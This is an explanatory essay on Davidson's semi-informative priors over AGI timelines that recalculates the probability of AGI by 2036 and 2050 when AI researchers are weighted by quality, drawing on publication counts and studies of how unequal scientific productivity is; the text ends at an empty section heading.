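# How quality-weighting AI researchers changes semi-informative priors on when AGI arrives

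## How a semi-informative prior turns research effort into a probability of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued it since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of artificial intelligence. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by extrapolating from the performance of existing systems, surveying experts, or estimating how much computation it would require. A semi-informative prior is a probability distribution over AGI's arrival date based instead on how much effort people have already spent without success, how much more they are likely to spend, and how long comparable technologies took to develop.

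The method comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report published in March 2021 by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Davidson asks what probability of AGI by a given year should be assigned by someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has received one bulletin a year since. The bulletin lists the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the computing power they used, and confirms that nobody has built AGI yet. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a starting probability that further evidence raises or lowers.

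### Laplace's rule and where it goes wrong

Two centuries ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past n days. A perfect record of three sunrises hardly justifies certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Updating on n sunrises then gives a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the next one, a result called the rule of succession. It works as if the observer had seen two extra days before starting to count, one with a sunrise and one without.

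For AGI, each calendar year counts as a trial. Every trial so far has failed, so after n failures the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures since 1956, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 0.80. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 20%.

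Laplace's rule gives far too high a probability of AGI in the early years of research, though its estimate for 2036 may look moderate. At Dartmouth in 1956, with no failures yet on record, the rule would have given a 50% probability of AGI within the first year of research and 91% within the first ten years, since 1 − (1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11) ≈ 0.91. As Davidson points out, ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and anyone in 1956 could have known that. The high starting estimate also makes the 2036 estimate too high, because under Laplace's rule the failures to date are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year.

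A related fault is that the rule's result depends on the length of a trial, even though that choice has no effect on AI research. The probability of AGI in the first decade drops to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month. This happens because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of producing AGI, however long the trial is.

### Four inputs and one formula

Davidson keeps Laplace's rule but makes four of its implicit assumptions adjustable. The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. The start year is when failures begin to count. The fourth input is the definition of a trial, which can be a year or some amount of research or computation.

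Write the first-trial probability as 1/N, the number of virtual successes as v and the number of failures as n. Laplace's two imaginary observations now become vN imaginary observations, of which v are successes, so the opening estimate is v/(vN), or 1/N. After n real failures it is v/(vN + n). Dividing top and bottom by v gives the updating formula:

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Here E(p) is the expected value of p, or the probability that the next trial succeeds. Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule. (Formally, the initial belief about p is a beta distribution, and it remains one after updating on successes and failures.) The denominator starts at N and grows by 1/v with each failure. E(p) depends mostly on the initial judgement while n/v is small compared with N, and mostly on the record of failure once n/v is much larger than N.

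Davidson's central values for calendar years are N = 300 and v = 1. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364, then 1/365 if that year fails too, and so on. The chance of continued failure over 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379, or 0.958. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure. The 64 failures lowered the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, which here means 299 years, so 64 years without AGI should not surprise someone who held this prior in 1956.

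Davidson arrived at 1/300 by looking at how long other ambitious undertakings took. He listed 11 goals that scientific and engineering fields had set themselves and reached, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list omits failures, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success in a century, which corresponds to 1/300. The historical frequency of technologies that transformed work suggested a ceiling of about 1/130, and data on famous mathematical conjectures gave roughly 1/170 a year. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and called all of these arguments fairly weak. Their weakness is a concern because the probability of AGI by 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9% across this range, and no other input has as much influence.

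The number of virtual successes expresses how firmly one holds the initial estimate. In Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the method, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an estimate that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures if there is one virtual success, but only to 1/110 if there are ten. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Using 0.5 in the example above would lower the result only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

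Moving the start year to 2000, about when computing power on the scale of the brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%. If the start year were instead 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, seven thousand years of failure would outweigh everything else. Davidson's method therefore weighted units of effort unequally from the start, counting an ancient year as less than a modern one in proportion to world population, economic growth or technological progress. With these weightings, the period before 1956 counts as between 139 and 220 trials.

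### Why a trial is a 1% increase in cumulative effort

If each calendar year is a trial, a year in which ten people work on AI counts the same as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, rather than as a single researcher-year. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000.

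The justification starts from a standard economic model of research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLA^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present researchers. A positive φ means earlier discoveries make them more productive, while a negative φ means the easy ideas have already been found and each further step is harder.

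Davidson adds two assumptions. The first is that φ is below 1. Evidence for this comes from the twentieth century, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady percentage rate. If φ were 1 or above, that rate should have risen with the number of researchers. The second assumption is that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of yielding AGI.

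The rest is short. Divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over time. The right-hand side becomes δR, where R is the total of all researcher-years to date, and the left-hand side becomes A^(1−φ)/(1−φ). Solving for A gives

A = kR^m, where m = 1/(1 − φ)

and k is another constant. Since φ is below 1, m is positive. Now raise R by 1%. A grows by a factor of 1.01^m, whatever the value of R beforehand. If φ is 0.5, for instance, m is 2 and technology advances by 2.01%. Every 1% increase in cumulative effort therefore brings the same percentage gain in technology and, by the second assumption, the same chance of AGI.

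A forecaster doesn't need to know φ exactly, because they set the chance per trial directly and so never need a value for m. But the boundary at φ = 1 matters, because there the integral gives a logarithm, each researcher-year raises technology by the same percentage, and the plain researcher-year would be the right trial.

The assumption that each 1% increase in technology has the same chance of producing AGI is less secure. One could as easily assume that each equal absolute increase in A has the same chance. Davidson rejects this because each successive 1% step would then be more likely to succeed than the last, and impressive breakthroughs do not seem to him to speed up in that way. He also wants the prior to spread its uncertainty about the required effort over many orders of magnitude, which the absolute version would not do. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about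 how a prior should represent ignorance, and the results depend heavily on them. Under the 1% rule, doubling cumulative effort always counts as about 70 trials, whether the total rises from ten researcher-years to twenty or from one million to two million.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the cumulative total soon grows at the same rate, and each year has the same number of trials. Faster growth means more trials a year. The forecast then depends on how quickly research effort grows and hardly at all on its absolute size. Davidson therefore set the chance per trial by comparing AI's growth with that of a typical research field.

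### The results of 2021 and the evidence behind them

Assuming no AGI by the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% with trials based on calendar years, 8% with trials based on researcher-years, and 15% with trials based on computation, where a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The estimates rise in that order mainly because research effort was growing unusually fast and computation even faster, so the same 16 years contain more trials. A weighted combination that gave some weight to AGI being impossible was also 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

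These figures date from 2021. Davidson calculated that five more years without AGI would by themselves lower the combined estimate from 8.0% to 4.6%, because fewer years would remain before 2036 and the record of failure would be longer.

The person in isolation is told nothing about the field's achievements or methods, so the prior leaves out benchmark results, comparisons between machines and people or between neural networks and brains, and estimates of how much of the work toward AGI is already done. It also omits AI researchers' opinions and arguments from physical limits. In 2021, the prior could not even include the judgment that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. Davidson thought at the time that leaving out such evidence made the near-term probabilities too high.

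Forecasts that do use such evidence now give much earlier dates than the prior does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends have central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2047. The definitions of AGI vary, and none exactly matches Davidson's. But his combined prior gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, and differences in definition can't explain so large a gap. Most of it has to come from evidence that the prior excludes by design. A semi-informative prior is therefore a starting point, and anyone persuaded by the evidence about capabilities will end up with a very different forecast.

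### Whether a "first trial" means anything

One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the copy of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, also rejected the starting point and called the model useless. The commenter argued that no clear-cut event counts as the first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability attached, and that an invention's chance of success isn't constant from the beginning. In the commenter's example, inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries and got nowhere, because the prerequisites were missing. The chance rose steeply later, as materials and theory improved. Another commenter replied that Edison found a working filament by brute force, trying thousands of plant materials, any of which might have worked. The critic answered that Edison's search came very late, after dozens of other people's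 designs, and was only a small part of the whole effort.

Davidson answers the complaint about meaning by saying that the trials are dispensable. One can divide research effort into chunks and state directly, as a basic judgement, how probable it is that AGI will need any given number of them. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI takes more than n chunks is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For N = 300 and chunks of one year, that is 299/363 for more than 64 years and 299/379 for more than 80. Dividing the second by the first gives 363/379, the probability that AGI takes more than 80 years given that it takes more than 64. The probability that it arrives within those 16 years is therefore 4.2%, the same as before, but calculated without a first trial or an unknown p.

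I think this reply is sound but has a drawback, as a Bayesian would naturally conclude. Davidson concedes the drawback, which is that without the trials there is no particular reason to prefer this family of curves over another.

 Put more plainly, the reply works, but the shape of the curve now needs a defence of its own.

That defence has to account for the light bulb. Davidson tried versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so that the chance of success starts near zero and rises for some decades. He held the probability of AGI in the first hundred years of research fixed and recalculated the 4.2%. It rose to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because a slow start moves probability from the early decades to later ones, including the present. This result assumes we don't know how many of the achievements remain. A critic who is confident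 that several independent ones remain will get a much lower number, but that confidence has to come from looking at AI systems, which is evidence that the prior leaves out.

### Researchers of unequal quality

The researcher-year version also needs an estimate of how fast AI research has grown since 1956. Davidson wanted the average growth in the number of AI researchers, "ideally controlling for their quality". His sources reported only the number of researchers at a single date, or the growth of conference attendance or published papers, so he used the number of papers as a proxy.

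L in the growth model is a headcount, so a year of work by the most productive person in the field adds as much to cumulative effort as a year of work by a newcomer who never finishes a project. If the average contribution per person has changed since 1956, or will change as the field expands, a headcount gives the wrong growth rate for R and therefore the wrong number of past and future trials. How much would the probability of AGI by 2036 or 2050 change if we weighted each researcher by their contribution?

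## The baseline calculation with a headcount of researchers

To see how much quality weights matter, a forecaster first needs the result from an unweighted headcount. The calculation takes three inputs from the calendar-year version: a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a start in 1956. It adds two yearly growth rates, one for AI research effort (the AI growth rate) and one for effort in a typical research field (the comparison growth rate).

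### Setting the chance per trial

A trial is now a 1% increase in cumulative effort, but the 1/300 chance is for a trial lasting a year. Davidson derived the chance for the new trial from this calendar-year figure, rather than from the number of researcher-years other ambitious technologies took. The 1/300 reflects how long research took in fields whose workforces were growing at some ordinary rate. If AI research had grown at that rate too, switching from years to researcher-years should leave the forecast unchanged. He therefore chose the chance per 1% increase that gives the same forecast in both versions for a field growing at the ordinary rate. AI's actual growth then moves the forecast up or down.

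He used 4.3% a year for ordinary growth. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers in American research and development grew at this average rate between 1930 and 2014. ("Effective" may mean that the figure already includes an adjustment for quality.) AI research would have grown at the same rate if it had remained a constant share of all American research.

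A field growing at 4.3% a year completes ln(1.043)/ln(1.01), or about 4.23, of the 1% trials each year. The calendar-year prior gives an even chance of success within 299 years, and in that time the field completes about 1,265 trials. With one virtual success, an even chance within 1,265 trials means a first-trial probability of 1/1,266. Using that probability for 1% trials reproduces the calendar-year answer exactly if research effort grows by 4.3% a year.

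How good is 4.3% as a measure of ordinary growth? Davidson concedes that any choice is somewhat arbitrary, since fields differ greatly. A national total also gives large fields more influence than small ones. It could come out at 4.3% with a few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones at 8%, and in that case the typical field would be growing much faster than the total. He therefore repeated the calculation with 8.6%, the high end of the individual fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. That change alone lowered his probability of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.1%. (The appendix table with these results carries the heading 4.3% by mistake.)

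The researcher-year version would also count growth twice for anyone who had already factored rapid growth in AI research into their choice of 1/300. Davidson says he tried to avoid this, and he advises anyone who did not to give more weight to the calendar-year version.

### From growth rates to a probability

Instead of working with thousands of 1% trials, it is easier to ask how many years a typical field would need to match one year of growth in AI. At 11% growth, AI's cumulative effort multiplies by 1.11 in a year. A field growing at 4.3% takes 2.48 years to do the same, because 1.043^2.48 ≈ 1.11. This number is the growth ratio:

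k = ln(1 + AI growth rate) / ln(1 + comparison growth rate) = ln(1.11) / ln(1.043) ≈ 2.48

Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as 2.48 calendar-equivalent trials, and the first-trial probability can stay at 1/300. The calculation uses logarithms because growth compounds; dividing 11 by 4.3 would give 2.56, which is slightly too high. If k were 2 instead of 2.48, the chance of AGI in the first 50 years of research would equal the chance that the calendar-year version assigns to the first 100.

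The conversion assumes that cumulative effort has grown at the same rate as the yearly number of researchers since 1956. That holds only if some research had already taken place. At 11% growth, the total by 1956 would have to be about 9.6 times that year's effort. Davidson states this assumption, which also avoids an infinite percentage increase in the first trial, since cumulative effort doesn't start from zero.

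Recall that, with one virtual success, AGI takes more than n trials with probability (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). Write β for N − 1, which is 299 when the first-trial probability is 1/300, and this becomes β/(β + n). Suppose that n₀ trials have failed by the date on which the forecast conditions, and that the total will reach n₁ by the target date. Dividing the probability for n₁ by the one for n₀ leaves (β + n₀)/(β + n₁), the chance that every trial in between fails. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of AGI by the target date:

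P = (n₁ − n₀)/(β + n₁)

The calculation also works with fractions of a trial, because splitting every trial into a hundred smaller ones multiplies β, n₀ and n₁ by a hundred and leaves the ratio unchanged.

If f is the number of trials still to come, the probability of AGI is P = f/(β + n₀ + f). A larger estimate of future effort raises this probability, while a larger estimate of past effort lowers it because past trials appear only in the denominator. Faster growth throughout AI's history raises both estimates, so the two effects partly offset each other.

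Davidson computed his published results by running the trials in code, so they are a check on the formula. For a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2020, n₀ is 64k and n₁ is 80k. The formula matches his printed figures at AI growth rates of 3%, 7%, 16% and 21%. At 11%, it gives 7.98%, while he prints 7.9%. His full table has 20 researcher-year results, because it also covers first-trial probabilities of 1/50, 1/100 and 1/1000. The formula matches 17 of them to the last printed digit and misses the other three by one unit in that digit.

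### The baseline case

The baseline case uses the same inputs but conditions on AGI not arriving by the end of 2026. This is a safe assumption under Davidson's demanding definition of AGI, because the central estimates in the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues reviewed in 2026 were still in the 2030s or later.

Seventy years at 2.48 trials a year make 173.5 trials by the end of 2026. Another 24.8 follow by the end of 2036, and 59.5 by the end of 2050. (These figures use the unrounded k.) The probabilities are

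by 2036: 24.8/(299 + 173.5 + 24.8) = 24.8/497.3 ≈ 5.0%

by 2050: 59.5/(299 + 173.5 + 59.5) = 59.5/532.0 ≈ 11.2%

With calendar years as trials, the same formula gives 10/379, or 2.6%, by 2036 and 24/393, or 6.1%, by 2050.

Counting researchers multiplies the number of future trials by 2.48, but it raises the forecast by a factor of only about 1.9 for 2036 and 1.8 for 2050, because it also means more failed trials in the past. In 1956, the chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2026 would have been 37% under the researcher-year prior, against 19% under the calendar-year prior. AGI's non-arrival is therefore stronger evidence of difficulty for someone who counts researchers.

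The table gives results for the five AI growth rates that Davidson used. The first two columns of probabilities assume no AGI by the end of 2020, and the last two assume none by the end of 2026.

| AI growth rate | Growth ratio k | By 2036, as printed by Davidson | By 2036, from the formula | By 2036, no AGI by 2026 | By 2050, no AGI by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
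| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| 11% (baseline) | 2.48 | 7.9% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11% | 11.0% | 6.8% | 15.0% |

Moving the conditioning date from 2020 to 2026 cuts the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 5.0%. The denominator depends only on the target date, so it stays at 497.3, while the numerator falls from 16 years of trials to ten. Most of the drop comes from the shorter window. As of the end of 2020, the probability of AGI within ten years was 5.1%, barely more than the 5.0% for the ten years after 2026.

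The later rows of the table show that faster growth adds progressively less to the probability. As k rises, β matters less, and the probability by 2036 approaches 10/80, or 12.5%. It cannot exceed this limit if the same growth rate applies before and after 2026. The corresponding limit for 2050 is 24/94, or 25.5%. Around the baseline, raising k by 10% moves the 2036 figure only from 5.0% to 5.3%. An error in the growth rate therefore has a limited effect if it applies to both past and future.

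The first-trial probability adds at least as much uncertainty. Raising it from 1/1000 to 1/100, the ends of Davidson's preferred range, raises the baseline probability of AGI by 2036 from 2.1% to 8.3%, and by 2050 from 4.8% to 17.9%.

The other two inputs, the number of virtual successes and the start date, matter more here than with calendar years because there are more failures to learn from. Using half a virtual success lowered Davidson's own researcher-year estimate from 7.9% to 5.8%, while starting in 2000 raised it to 10%. He treated the two adjustments as roughly cancelling out. In the baseline case, starting in 2000 would give a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 14.1% chance by 2050.

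### Where the 11% comes from

Davidson took the AI growth rate from the 2019 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly compilation of statistics on the field. It shows peer-reviewed AI papers rising from 10,319 to 88,429 over 20 years, or by 11.4% a year. Papers grow at the same rate as researchers only if output per person stays constant. The baseline also applies this rate to a period more than three times as long as the 20 years of data.

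His other sources give widely different growth rates. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. AI publications in OECD data grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year over the last ten of those years. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had applied Laplace's rule to AI in an unpublished article, put the growth in researchers between 3% and 12%. The OECD series covers far more of AI's history than the others, which is a reason to take its 9% seriously. That rate would lower the baseline results to 4.4% by 2036 and 10.0% by 2050.

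Two more of Davidson's sources count people at a single date. One found 22,400 researchers who published in 2019, 19% more than in 2018. The other, a study by the Chinese technology company Tencent, put the worldwide total at 200,000 in 2017. Davidson assumed that the field had ten researchers in 1956, which gives growth rates of 13% and 17% a year. The counts differ ninefold, but the growth rates differ by only four percentage points because the difference is spread over six decades. The guess about 1956 affects the growth rate as much as the modern count does. With a hundred researchers in 1956 instead of ten, the smaller count would imply growth of 9% a year instead of 13%.

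### What newer counts measure

Publications are still the easiest thing to count. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts roughly 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. Growth averaged 8.8% a year but was only 6.3% in the final year. The figures cover English-language computer science work that an automatic classifier labels as AI, including preprints, books and dissertations as well as journal and conference papers. They can't simply extend the 2019 edition's series, which didn't reach 88,429 papers until the late 2010s.

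A much smaller count of AI publications gives similar growth. In July 2025 the research technology company Digital Science released an analysis of its Dimensions database by its chief executive, Daniel Hook (Ellis 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). According to Research Information's *China outpacing rest of the world in AI research*, Hook found just under 10,000 AI publications in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024, or growth of about 7.8% a year. His 2024 total is less than a quarter of Stanford's, so the two must define AI research very differently. The difference matters little here because the researcher-year prior depends on growth, not size.

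Counts of people differ even more. Stanford HAI also reports data from the company Zeki, which identifies AI authors and inventors outside China from their research, datasets and models. For 2025, Zeki found 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed is about 523,000. Information Today cites Hook's report as counting 30,000 active AI researchers in China, a talent pool that it says "dwarfs its rivals". Both statements can be true only if the two analyses use quite different definitions of an AI researcher.

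Applying Davidson's method to the total of 523,000, with ten researchers in 1956, gives growth of 17% a year. This is probably too high. A definition broad enough to include half a million people today would also have included more than ten in 1956, such as people working on related problems in statistics and control engineering. Growth of 11% a year would require about 390 researchers in 1956, which seems possible.

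Conference attendance has risen fastest. NeurIPS (2025), the largest machine-learning conference, reports attendance of 1,354 in 2010 and 8,008 in 2017. Stanford HAI puts NeurIPS attendance in 2025 at 26,380, out of 101,120 at the major conferences it tracks. NeurIPS attendance thus grew by 22% a year over the 15 years, slowing from 29% a year before 2017 to 16% afterwards. The totals across conferences count someone who attends three conferences three times, and recent totals include remote participants.

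Submissions have grown faster still. Joanne, a contributor to a web forum on peer review, gives 3,240 submissions to NeurIPS in 2017. NeurIPS reports about 21,600 for 2025, which implies growth of 27% a year. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, posted on the same forum by a user named root (2025), gives 19,797 submissions to the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Submissions don't give a headcount of researchers, because most papers have several authors and many authors submit more than one paper. Authors also resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, so adding up the conferences would count some papers twice.

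The next table applies each of these growth rates to the whole period from 1956 to 2050, with everything else as in the baseline case.

| Measure | Source | Period measured | Yearly growth | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers (baseline) | AI Index 2019, via Davidson | 20 years to the late 2010s | 11% | 5.0% | 11.2% |
| English-language publications in computer science | Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
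| Publications in Dimensions | Research Information | 2000–2024 | 7.8% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| Authors and inventors outside China, assuming ten in 1956 | Stanford HAI | 1956–2025 | 17% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Attendance at NeurIPS | NeurIPS and Stanford HAI | 2010–2025 | 22% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Submissions to NeurIPS | Joanne and NeurIPS | 2017–2025 | 27% | 7.5% | 16.4% |

The growth rates in the last two rows can't have held for the whole history of the field. At 22% a year, ten researchers in 1956 would have become about nine million by 2025, and at 27%, well over a hundred million. Conference growth reflects a recent boom, and a forecast that allowed growth to change over time would apply those rates only to recent years.

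Without the conference figures, the newer measures give a probability of AGI between 4.0% and 6.2% by 2036 and between 9.2% and 13.8% by 2050. The baseline growth rate of 11% gives probabilities inside both ranges. The publication counts alone would support a rate nearer 8% or 9%, but they measure papers, and the one recent count of people suggests faster growth. Keeping 11% also means that any difference from Davidson's published figures comes from the later conditioning date or the quality weights, not from a new estimate of growth.

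## Ways to weight researchers by quality

A quality weight counts a researcher's year as more or less than one, according to expected contribution. Adding up the weights of everyone at work in a given year gives that year's effective effort. If L is the headcount and q is the average weight, effective effort is

E = L × q

The researcher-year version depends on the growth rate of effective effort (E), so the unit of quality doesn't matter. Doubling every weight in every year leaves that rate unchanged. E grows more slowly than headcount only if average quality (q) falls, and faster only if q rises. To build the series, a forecaster needs a headcount for each year and a way to estimate how q has changed since 1956.

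### How unequal scientific output is

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists and physicists. He found that the number of authors with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). So roughly a quarter as many people wrote two papers as wrote one, and a ninth as many wrote three. About 60% wrote a single paper.

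The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a more extreme pattern in 1963, in which √N of a field's N authors write half of its papers. That would be 100 people (1%) in a field of 10,000 and 200 people (0.5%) in a field of 40,000.

Price's rule fits data badly. *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"* derives the probability distribution that satisfies the rule exactly, and reports no empirical support for it as a model of how much people publish. Lotka's pattern helps to explain the failure, because Price's rule follows from it approximately if the pattern holds even for the most prolific authors. In a field of 10,000, about 6,000/n authors would then have n or more papers. The hundred or so with at least 58 papers would write half the total, but the most prolific author would have about 6,000, which is more than anyone writes. Lotka's own data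 give little support for the pattern among the most prolific authors, since Bensman and Smolinsky (2017) found that he discarded an extreme amount of the upper tail before fitting his curve, and fitted it using a method that statisticians now consider unreliable.

More recent figures show much less concentration, at least among established scientists. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review by Daniel and Todd, estimates that the most prolific 1% write 4.0% of papers and the most cited 1% receive about 7% of citations. In jobs such as cooking, the top 1% account for 3.7% of output. The scientific figures come from curves that Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted in 2016 to the careers of 2,887 physicists. Under Price's rule, the top 54 physicists would have written half the papers, but under the fitted curve they wrote less than 7%.

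This comparison is somewhat unfair to Price, because Sinatra's sample includes only people who published at least ten papers over at least 20 years. Most authors don't meet those criteria, and including them would make output look more unequal. Measured inequality also depends on the journal. Among authors with at least the equivalent of one solo paper in *Nature*, the top 1% account for 14% of the papers.

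To separate ability from luck, Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as the product of a personal factor fixed for each scientist and a random factor drawn for each paper. Luck largely determines how many citations a single paper gets, but it averages out over a career, so the personal factor explains most of the inequality in career totals. Even so, the personal factor is only mildly unequal, with the top 1% of scientists holding 3.1% of the total.

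The personal factor may not be ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which authors copy references from one another's papers could produce the same pattern even if they were all equally talented. Earlier work on misprints that spread from one reference list to the next suggested that authors copy about 80% of their citations. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's forum post said that researchers tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. Either effect would make citations exaggerate differences in the quality of people's work.

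### Unequal quality and falling average quality

Suppose a field grows from 10,000 researchers to 40,000, and the best 1% of the original members did half the work. If the 30,000 newcomers come from the same quality distribution, about 300 of them will be as good as the original top 100. The top group quadruples along with the rest of the field, so effective effort quadruples too. This holds whether the top 1% did 4% of the work or 90%.

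The general reason is that, by the law of large numbers, the total quality of N people drawn independently from one distribution approaches N times the mean, provided the mean is finite. If Lotka's pattern continued without limit, the mean would not be finite. Larger fields would then contain ever more prolific people, so the average would rise with field size and effective effort would grow faster than headcount. In the example, total output would grow about 4.6-fold.

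Quality-weighted growth is slower than headcount growth if newcomers are worse on average than existing researchers, or if only the very best count, even when the quality distribution stays the same. Suppose quality follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so the chance that a researcher's quality exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. In a field of N people, the expected number above x is N/x², which equals one when x = √N. The expected quality of the best researcher is about 1.77√N. When the field quadruples from 10,000 to 40,000 people, this rises from 177 to 354, while expected total quality rises from 20,000 to 80,000.

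The square root comes from the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the best researcher in the larger field would be only 59% better than the best in the smaller one. With the distribution that Sinatra and colleagues fitted to the personal factor, the best would be about 17% better, although this extends their curve well beyond the few thousand scientists they studied.

Counting only the best researchers would make sense if AGI depended on a single insight that only the ablest person could have, but most research is less like that. Another comment on Daniel and Todd's post argues that when a funder supports a slightly weaker scientist, the best one uses the results anyway. The growth model behind the researcher-year version also adds up everyone's contributions.

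Price's rule describes how a field divides its output and is compatible with any total, so it is not a further reason to count a field of N people as √N effective researchers. If a field grows from 10,000 to 40,000 people, the rule implies that its core grows from 100 to 200. Total output doubles only if each core member produces the same amount as before. Output per person across the whole field would then halve. This assumes that average quality falls, and Price's rule offers no evidence for that.

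### Evidence that average quality has fallen

The best evidence that researchers' average ability has fallen covers American research as a whole. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the number of researchers in the United States rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their average ability fell by 49%. An updated appendix from July 2026 puts the fall at 52.6% by 2021. Researchers grew from 0.6% to 1.4% of the labour force between 1960 and 2017, and Ekerdt and Wu argue that this expansion must have brought in less able people.

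Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their pay, since ability can't be observed directly. In surveys that followed the same people over several years, researchers who left for other work had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Earnings among researchers have also spread out since 1960, as one would expect if less able people had joined. Ekerdt and Wu then fit a model in which people choose whether to attend college and whether to do research, and estimate the mix of abilities that would produce these patterns. In the model, the growth of college education accounts for nearly all of the decline.

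The estimate depends heavily on the widening spread of earnings, as the authors' sensitivity tests show. If American earnings became more unequal for reasons unrelated to the mix of ability, such as a growing premium on skill, the model overstates the fall. But two other kinds of evidence also suggest a fall. Ekerdt and Wu compared test scores in two generations of a long-running survey and found lower scores among the later generation's scientists and engineers, with no such shift among other workers. They also compared inventors whose patents date from the same year, and found that those who had entered in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who had entered in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the recent entrants had less experience, and that inventors may now have to learn more before they can contribute.

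Rapid growth also makes a field younger, which could raise or lower average quality. *Publish or Perish* (2023), an analysis of 5.6 million biomedical articles, finds that more capable authors have longer publishing careers, so a group of beginners includes many weaker researchers who will later leave. But it also finds that the quality of each person's work declines over their career, so a younger field has more people at their most creative.

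AI may not follow the national pattern. The field is small enough to recruit from physics, mathematics and the rest of computing, and rising pay and prestige may have attracted stronger researchers than it drew in the 1970s. Ekerdt and Wu's figure doesn't measure AI researchers, but a forecaster could reasonably use it as a severe case for AI.

### Fixed multipliers by tier

The simplest scheme sorts researchers into tiers and gives each tier a multiplier. This requires a count of each tier at several dates and some basis for the multipliers. Daniel and Todd's citation shares imply weights of roughly 10 for the top 1% of scientists, 4 for the next 9% and 1 for everybody else. The field of 10,000 then has an effective effort of

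100 × 10 + 900 × 4 + 9,000 × 1 = 13,600

If the same proportions hold at 40,000 researchers, effective effort is 54,400, four times as much. If every newcomer belongs to the lowest tier, it is 43,600, which is 3.2 times as much and only about a fifth below the total with constant proportions.

If the tiers are percentiles, the scheme can't show a decline in average quality, because the top 1% of a field is always 1% of it and the average stays constant by construction. Each tier has to represent the same level of quality in 1976 as in 2026. Good multipliers are also scarce. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, observe that the distribution of productivity across individual researchers "has remained elusive" for economists.

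### Counting only researchers above a threshold

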